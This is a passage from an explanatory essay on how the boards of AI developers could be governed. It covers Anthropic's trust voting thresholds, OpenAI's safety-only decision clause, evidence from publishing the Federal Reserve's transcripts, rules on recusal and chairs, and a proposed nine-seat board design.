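The amendment could pass by either of two routes, and the first, which required 85% of the votes, was not necessarily the harder. Stockholders with 16% of the votes could block that route, but the amendment might still pass by the second. To block the second, opponents needed enough votes within one of the groups. If the seven founders held equal amounts of voting stock, any two of them would have had nearly 29% of the founders' votes, enough to block the second route.

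Both routes also required approval from 75% of the board. In 2024, when the charter provided for five directors, that meant four votes. Once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to support the change. If the same rule applied to seven directors, it would take six votes, including at least three of the trust's four. Stockholders who disliked a delay therefore could not have removed the trust's powers by either route without convincing most of the directors the trust had chosen.

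The old formula cannot have survived the listing word for word. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes a new structure with five classes of common stock, which leaves no obvious place for separate votes by preferred stockholders. There is probably still some way to end the trust's power, because KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the filing addresses the possibility that the trust's special share goes away. The blogger thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. If so, ending the trust's power probably depends on votes from their special classes of stock rather than on 85% of all votes, though the exact threshold is unclear.

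Even if the 85% threshold survived, its effect would be different now. The founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote, and Financial Express puts the Class A holders' combined share at 49.9%. If the Class F share counted in a vote on the trust, outside investors could not reach 85%, or even a bare majority, without the founders. If the founders voted the Class F share with them, the investors would still need about 70% of the Class A votes, some of which the founders hold.

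This weakens an argument Fried made before the listing. He told Fortune that the trustees would avoid going too far because investors could throw them out (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). On either reading of the new rules, ordinary investors cannot do that on their own. Trustees who want to keep their powers now have more reason to worry about what the founders think, and the founders include the chief executive, whom the trust's directors are supposed to oversee.

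## Which rules on membership and meetings reduce conflict?

Rules about who joins the board and how it meets can affect directors' views while they are still forming, and whether directors are honest about them. Voting thresholds matter later, once directors have made up their minds. The best-tested membership or meeting rule is to keep the board's discussions private. The evidence for most of the others is indirect.

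### Nominating without instructing

A constituency can have the right to choose a director but not to instruct them or remove them early. The board still gets someone who knows the group and has some of its trust, but the director has less reason to fear the group's anger.

In laboratory experiments, negotiators settled for slightly less when their clients could not punish them. Germany's coal and steel law bans instructions to board members, but the studies of German boards do not isolate the ban's effect.

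In Gibbs and Judd's model of committee bargaining, a group may do best by choosing a representative whose views are closer to the centre than its own, and it never does best by choosing a more extreme one. Staff who want no delay to a new model might therefore do better with a director who would accept a two-month delay. The laboratory evidence suggests the opposite, since representatives of hawks did better than representatives of doves. But the negotiators in those experiments needed each other's agreement, whereas a board can outvote its most stubborn member.

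Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, suggest allowing a member's removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never because of the member's substantive decisions. They discuss panels that advise or oversee AI companies, not boards of directors, and they reason about the options without testing them. A Delaware company could give its directors some of this protection by staggering their terms, because stockholders can then normally remove them only for cause.

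The drawback is that a group cannot quickly replace a director it regrets choosing. If the employees' director becomes too friendly with management, the staff must wait for the next election. The rule also does little if the group controls something else the director wants, as a venture capital firm does when its own partner sits on the board and depends on the firm for a career.

Alternatively, the group can nominate several people and let someone else choose among them. At US public pension funds, board members whom officials picked from such lists were associated with better returns than elected members. The main benefit may be that someone checks the candidates' experience. If management does the checking, though, employees will reasonably suspect it of choosing whoever will give it the least trouble.

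### Choosing people who cross the lines

A board can try to weaken the faultline between employees' and investors' directors by looking for people such as a finance manager in her fifties among the staff and a former engineer among the investors. The Flemish and Dutch studies linked weaker faultlines with less conflict or fewer perceived factions, but neither followed boards that had changed their membership to weaken a faultline.

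Choosing members whose backgrounds cut across stakeholder groups can leave the board less informed. A finance manager may get on better with the investors' directors than an engineer would, but she is less likely to know that a team skipped its safety tests.

A good mix of skills and backgrounds is hard to arrange when each group chooses its board members separately. *Making representation work in the boardroom* (Taylor, 2025) recommends combining elected, appointed and co-opted members, with published standards for skills and diversity. Taylor is a British governance consultant, and this is practical advice rather than research. A board could follow it by letting the groups choose first and then using the appointed seats to fill the gaps. This will not help much if the groups want incompatible things. For example, a former engineer who represents an investment fund will probably still oppose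 a delay if the fund needs its money back this year.

### Terms and independent seats

Short terms keep directors worried about re-election, but long terms give them more reason to hold out for a better option later, which made deadlock worse in the model by Donaldson and colleagues. A single long, non-renewable term removes the worry about re-election but not the reason to wait. It still looks worthwhile for representative seats, because many experiments have found that accountability affects bargaining, whereas deadlock in the model occurs only when directors have very strong biases.

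According to Schuett and colleagues, members of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice. Renewal lets a board keep experienced people, but it makes members depend on whoever decides whether they stay.

Independent directors can break ties between groups, as they often do on the boards of start-ups, but deciding who counts as independent is difficult. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. The board itself decides who meets this standard, and Not For Private Gain warns that it may interpret the standard too generously.

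The choice of the first independent members matters most. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee with enough time and expertise should appoint them. They also suggest that members should then choose their own successors, so that the company cannot gradually change the panel's direction. The drawback is that the panel becomes self-appointing, which critics already complain about at OpenAI and Anthropic.

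### What a written purpose can do

Faultlines were less closely linked to conflict on Flemish boards whose members shared goals. A company cannot make its directors agree by writing a goal down, but it can limit the reasons on which they may base decisions.

Suppose the board is discussing a six-month delay that would eliminate 300 jobs. The investors' director talks about lost revenue, the employees' director about the jobs and the public-interest director about the risk of an accident. They have no common scale for weighing these concerns, so they bargain. If the board's rules allow only one question, such as whether the delay makes the public safer, all three have to argue about the same evidence. The employees' director can also tell the staff afterwards that the rules did not let her consider their jobs.

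OpenAI has a rule like this. Under the memorandum, the company's charter must require directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Directors of a public benefit corporation usually have to balance these interests with its public benefit.

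Read literally, the words "any other interest" exclude jobs as well as profits. If OpenAI had an employees' director, she could tell the board what she knew about the tests but could not oppose the delay just to save the 300 jobs. This should make a discussion of safety less like a negotiation, but it would also keep employees from being represented on one of the things they care about most.

OpenAI's mission is so broad that a determined director could use it to get around the clause. For example, a director who wants an early release can argue that a delay would deprive humanity of new medicines. The Trados directors similarly found it easy to give respectable reasons for a sale that suited them.

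Not For Private Gain criticizes the clause for not explicitly covering other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. The directors could apparently consider stockholders' interests when deciding whether to lobby against a safety law, but not when deciding whether to release a model that the law would have restricted.

The clause also leaves the financial incentives in place. The OpenAI Foundation will receive extra shares in the company if the value of its shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain fears that this could bias the Foundation's safety committee towards speed. The committee's members know about the money even though they are not allowed to consider it.

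Enforcement depends mainly on the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can intervene if the committee lets a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. They would need evidence of what the members considered, so *Not For Private Gain* calls for the committee to record its reasons when it makes each decision. Until someone tests the clause in court, it is probably most useful in meetings, where a chair can cite it to stop a discussion of next quarter's revenue.

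### Why an audience can make representatives posture

Publishing a board's discussions would help constituents and the public hold directors to account, but it could also lead directors to posture for them. The political scientist David Stasavage published a model of this in 2007. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, summarise an earlier version, in which representatives want their constituents to think they are unbiased, so in public discussions they may propose whatever their constituents most prefer.

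For example, suppose management wants the six-month delay. The staff think there is a 30% chance that the test results are bad enough to justify it and a 20% chance that their director now sides with management. A loyal director would support the delay only if the results justified it, while a disloyal one would support it regardless.

If she argues for the delay in public, the probability that she is disloyal is

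0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.45.

If she argues for the delay, the staff's suspicion more than doubles, even if she is loyal and the test results are terrible, whereas it falls to zero if she argues against it. A director who cares enough about her reputation will therefore oppose the delay whatever results she has read. The staff then learn nothing about the tests from her opposition, so the openness does not even make them better informed.

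If the board votes for a delay in a private meeting, the staff learn the decision but not how each director voted. A director who represents the staff can therefore say what she thinks at much less risk. Publishing each director's vote would remove some of this protection.

### What happened when the Fed published its transcripts

The best evidence on openness comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. When full, it consists of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve (the Fed) in Washington and the presidents of its 12 regional banks. Twelve of these 19 members can vote at any one time.

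Staff had taped the Federal Open Market Committee's meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993 most members discovered that typed transcripts had survived. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed released the old transcripts and later agreed to publish new ones after five years. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

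Because the change came as a surprise, researchers can compare how members spoke before and after they learned that outsiders would read their words. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members became less willing to disagree with the chairman. Using Ellen Meade's data, Swank and colleagues found that voting members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposal in 48 of 325 stated opinions (15%) over 32 meetings from 1989 to 1992, and in 27 of 320 (8%) over 32 meetings from 1994 to 1997. Formal votes against him fell from 35 to 13.

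Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to analyse what members said in the four years before the change and the four years after it. They examined two parts of each meeting separately. In the economic discussion, members present views they have prepared over several weeks. In the policy discussion, the chairman proposes what to do about interest rates and the others respond. The table shows how the average member's contribution changed.

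| | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Up about 10% (borderline) | Up 30% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | Down 16% |
| Questions | No clear change | Down 29% |
| Numbers mentioned | Up 53% | Up 45% |

Members gave longer speeches with more figures and asked each other fewer questions. Some of the change in the policy discussion may not be real, because the Fed began lightly editing its transcripts after 1993 and may have removed short interruptions.

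To get around this problem, Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more. In the policy discussion, newcomers cut back their questions and statements more than veterans did and became less likely to use the language of dissent. But in the economic discussion they brought more data and covered a wider range of topics, which suggests they had prepared more.

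Colleagues' later remarks, including Greenspan's, also followed the newcomers' topics more closely than before. Hansen and coauthors conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. That conclusion assumes that similar topics are a sign of influence, but Greenspan could have talked about a newcomer's topic without letting it affect the interest rate.

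The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Meade and Stasavage measured whether members on average became less willing to dissent, while Hansen and colleagues measured whether newcomers changed more than veterans. When Hansen and colleagues applied their own method to Meade and Stasavage's record of dissent, they found a change in the same direction, but not a statistically significant one. Both teams found more conformity, and Hansen and colleagues, who also looked for better preparation, found that as well.

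### Where the real discussion went

Some of the missing disagreement may have been voiced before the meetings instead. Governors voiced disagreement in 5 cases, down from 17, while the number for regional presidents fell only from 31 to 22. The governors work in the same building and could talk beforehand. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, recalled that they met the day before the official meeting and said he considered that exchange of ideas more genuine. The regional presidents did not attend these earlier meetings.

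Swank and colleagues argue that we should expect this when members want to look competent. If everybody attends the private meeting, it replaces the official one. If only some attend, the others' information may come too late to influence the decision. However, private meetings cannot explain everything, because Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects among the regional presidents alone. The governors had also changed, and the new ones may have agreed with Greenspan more often.

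These findings are fairly good evidence against publishing transcripts of an AI developer's board meetings. Even a five-year delay did not prevent the change at the Fed. Company directors can also meet privately much more easily than the Fed's committee, which follows a policy similar to a federal open-meetings law. However, the committee's members were experts protecting their reputations, not representatives who needed to please those who chose them. Stasavage's model suggests that representatives might react more strongly, but the Fed studies do not show that.

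Complete secrecy also has drawbacks, since it took a lawsuit to reveal that OpenAI's safety committee had asked for a delay. A board could instead publish its decisions, the vote counts and the main arguments, without naming who made them. It could also let a regulator read the full minutes in confidence. Directors might still write those minutes with the regulator in mind, but a regulator is less likely than angry voters to punish a director for changing their mind.

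### The chair

*How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2025) examines the Fed's transcripts from 1966 to 1990. A summary of the research, *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), reports that the chair's preferred policy change passed almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences had only a weak effect. Discussion still influenced how the committee framed its options and assessed risks.

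This probably overstates the chair's power somewhat, because a chair who sees a majority forming may adjust to it. Alan Blinder, a former governor, wrote that even a dominant chairman sometimes has to move towards his colleagues to keep their support. Still, the chair can clearly matter more than any other member, so a board with representatives should choose its chair carefully.

As Federal Reserve chair, Greenspan usually said little in the economic discussion, then spoke first in the policy discussion. New members raised new topics during the economic discussion but conformed during the policy discussion. The order of speaking may not have caused this difference, but the pattern is a reason for a board to discuss the facts before anyone proposes a decision, and to have the chair speak last. This would make meetings longer. Having the chair speak last will also achieve little if everyone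 already knows what the chair wants, as the governors often did because Greenspan had visited them before meetings.

Taylor wants chairs to meet representatives privately before board meetings so that representatives can ask basic questions without embarrassment. He also suggests setting aside time on the agenda for reports from constituencies, separate from the decision. These are sensible ideas if the chair uses the private meetings to answer questions and not to collect votes, which would recreate the Fed's problem. A chair chosen by one group will be tempted to collect votes.

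### Information and recusal

Directors cannot deliberate properly if some of them know much more than others. Every director should get the same papers at the same time, including the test results as well as management's summary of them. OpenAI's memorandum gives the chair of the safety committee fairly broad access for an observer. The chair may attend the board's committee meetings as well as board meetings, and must receive any extra information the board gets about safety and security.

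Equal access to information does not help when management keeps it from the whole board, as when OpenAI's directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Schuett and colleagues point out that companies may withhold information, send it late or bury it in long documents. They recommend that boards check management's account, which may be too positive, against what internal auditors, outside experts and a few trusted employees say. However, employees who report wrongdoing may be too negative.

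Oversight takes time and money. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI's safety committee to have full-time staff, since part-time directors can hardly oversee thousands of employees. If directors have to ask management to pay for an outside test, management can delay it. Meta avoids some of this problem by funding its Oversight Board's trust several years in advance.

Wider access also increases the risk of leaks. A director who represents investors might pass the test results to a fund that owns a competitor, which is roughly what Zync accused Porsche's director of doing. A confidentiality rule can forbid this, but it will not reassure colleagues who already distrust the director, and they will start to hold the real discussion elsewhere.

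Recusal means that a director with a conflict of interest stays out of a decision. Schuett and colleagues say such members must abstain. Taylor would exclude anyone whom others could realistically suspect of bias. Applied strictly, Taylor's test would remove the employees' directors from every vote on redundancies and the investors' directors from every vote on a sale, even though their groups wanted seats in order to take part in those votes.

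A narrower rule would exclude directors only for a personal stake that most of their group does not share. Suppose a board is voting on whether to cut 300 of a company's 5,000 jobs. The employees' director would have to sit out the vote if her own job were among the 300, but if she only represented those workers, she could disclose the connection and vote. Disclosure would not remove her bias, and a Delaware court might still treat her as conflicted. Broader recusal would reduce bias more, but on some boards nearly everyone owns shares, so almost nobody would be left to vote.

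### Committees and induction

Small committees discuss things more easily and decide faster, but they can also let one group settle a question before the others see it. OpenAI's memorandum reserves the committees on audit and risk, pay, and nominations for independent directors. An employee elected to the board by staff could not join any of them, because employees do not count as independent. The rule protects the committees from managers, but it would leave that director out of much of the board's work.

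Schuett and colleagues suggest that some members of an ethics board attend research meetings and that engineers be invited to the board's meetings. A safety committee could do the same to get information without giving every group a seat. They also warn that an ethics board will be slow in an emergency if only the company can call extra meetings. The same is true of a safety committee that has to wait for the chief executive to call a meeting.

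New representatives often don't know what the job requires. Taylor recommends a written role description that candidates sign before they stand for election, and the same training for elected and appointed members. OpenAI's memorandum requires people who sit on both the nonprofit's board and the company's to receive yearly training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide this training, so these directors learn their duties partly from the company they oversee.

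Training costs little and can correct honest mistakes, such as an employee director's belief that a staff poll binds her. It is unlikely to change the behavior of a director who understands the duty but wants to keep the seat.

### A design for nine seats

Suppose an AI developer wants investors, employees and the public to have a say on a board of nine. Each group gets two nominees, and three independent directors fill the remaining seats. The public-interest nominees come from an outside trust. The chief executive attends without a vote.

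A majority is five votes. Any two groups have only four, so they need the vote of at least one independent director or someone from the third group. The three independents cannot decide anything alone, and all three groups together can outvote them.

In the table, "tested" means researchers have measured the effect of something close to the rule, though not at an AI developer. "Inferred" means the rule follows from evidence about something related, and "untested" means it is supported only by argument or by an example whose effect wasn't measured.

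| Choice | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Groups cannot instruct or recall their nominees | Inferred | Experiments on accountable negotiators |
| Each group proposes three people for each seat, and the independents choose one | Inferred | Returns at US pension funds |
| Appointments cross differences in age and profession | Inferred | Surveys of Flemish and Dutch boards |
| Single six-year terms, with three seats changing every two years | Untested | Trade-off between re-election and waiting |
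| Two seats for each group and three independents | Untested | Start-ups use independents as tie-breakers, but nobody has measured how they vote |
| Directors consider only public safety when deciding on releases | Untested | Adapted from OpenAI's clause |
| Discussions stay private | Tested | Studies of the Fed |
| The board publishes reasons and vote totals without names | Inferred | Stasavage's model of posturing |
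| Facts come before proposals, and the chair speaks last | Inferred | Differences between the Fed's two discussions |
| All directors get the same papers and can question safety staff alone | Untested | Advice from Schuett and colleagues, and OpenAI's experience |
| Directors leave a vote only for an unusual personal stake | Untested | A compromise between recusal and representation |
| A mixed safety committee can halt releases | Untested | OpenAI's committee has similar power |
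| All nominees get the same induction | Untested | Advice from Taylor |
| Simple majority after discussion | Tested | Laboratory experiments on group decisions |

The safety committee has five members: both public-interest nominees, one nominee from each of the other groups, and an independent chair. Any three can halt a release, and any two can call a meeting.

All nine directors receive the test results a week before they discuss the six-month delay, and they write down their positions privately. The head of safety answers their questions without the chief executive in the room. A director nominated by employees mentions that one team skipped some of its tests. The committee then votes three to two for the delay, with the investors' and employees' nominees against.

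The full board then decides what to do about the 300 jobs, and here it may consider everyone's interests. One of the employees' directors would lose her own job, so she leaves the meeting. If the remaining eight directors tie four to four, the redundancies do not go ahead and the board has to look for another plan.

This arrangement separates decisions on safety from decisions on severance pay so that the employees' directors cannot trade their votes on safety for better severance. The drawback is that two negotiators often both do better when they can trade across issues.

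The design is weakest in how it appoints independents. One nominee from each group would have to approve each new independent, and the remaining independents would choose if the groups could not agree within two months. If investors controlled those appointments, their two nominees and three friendly independents would have five of the nine votes.
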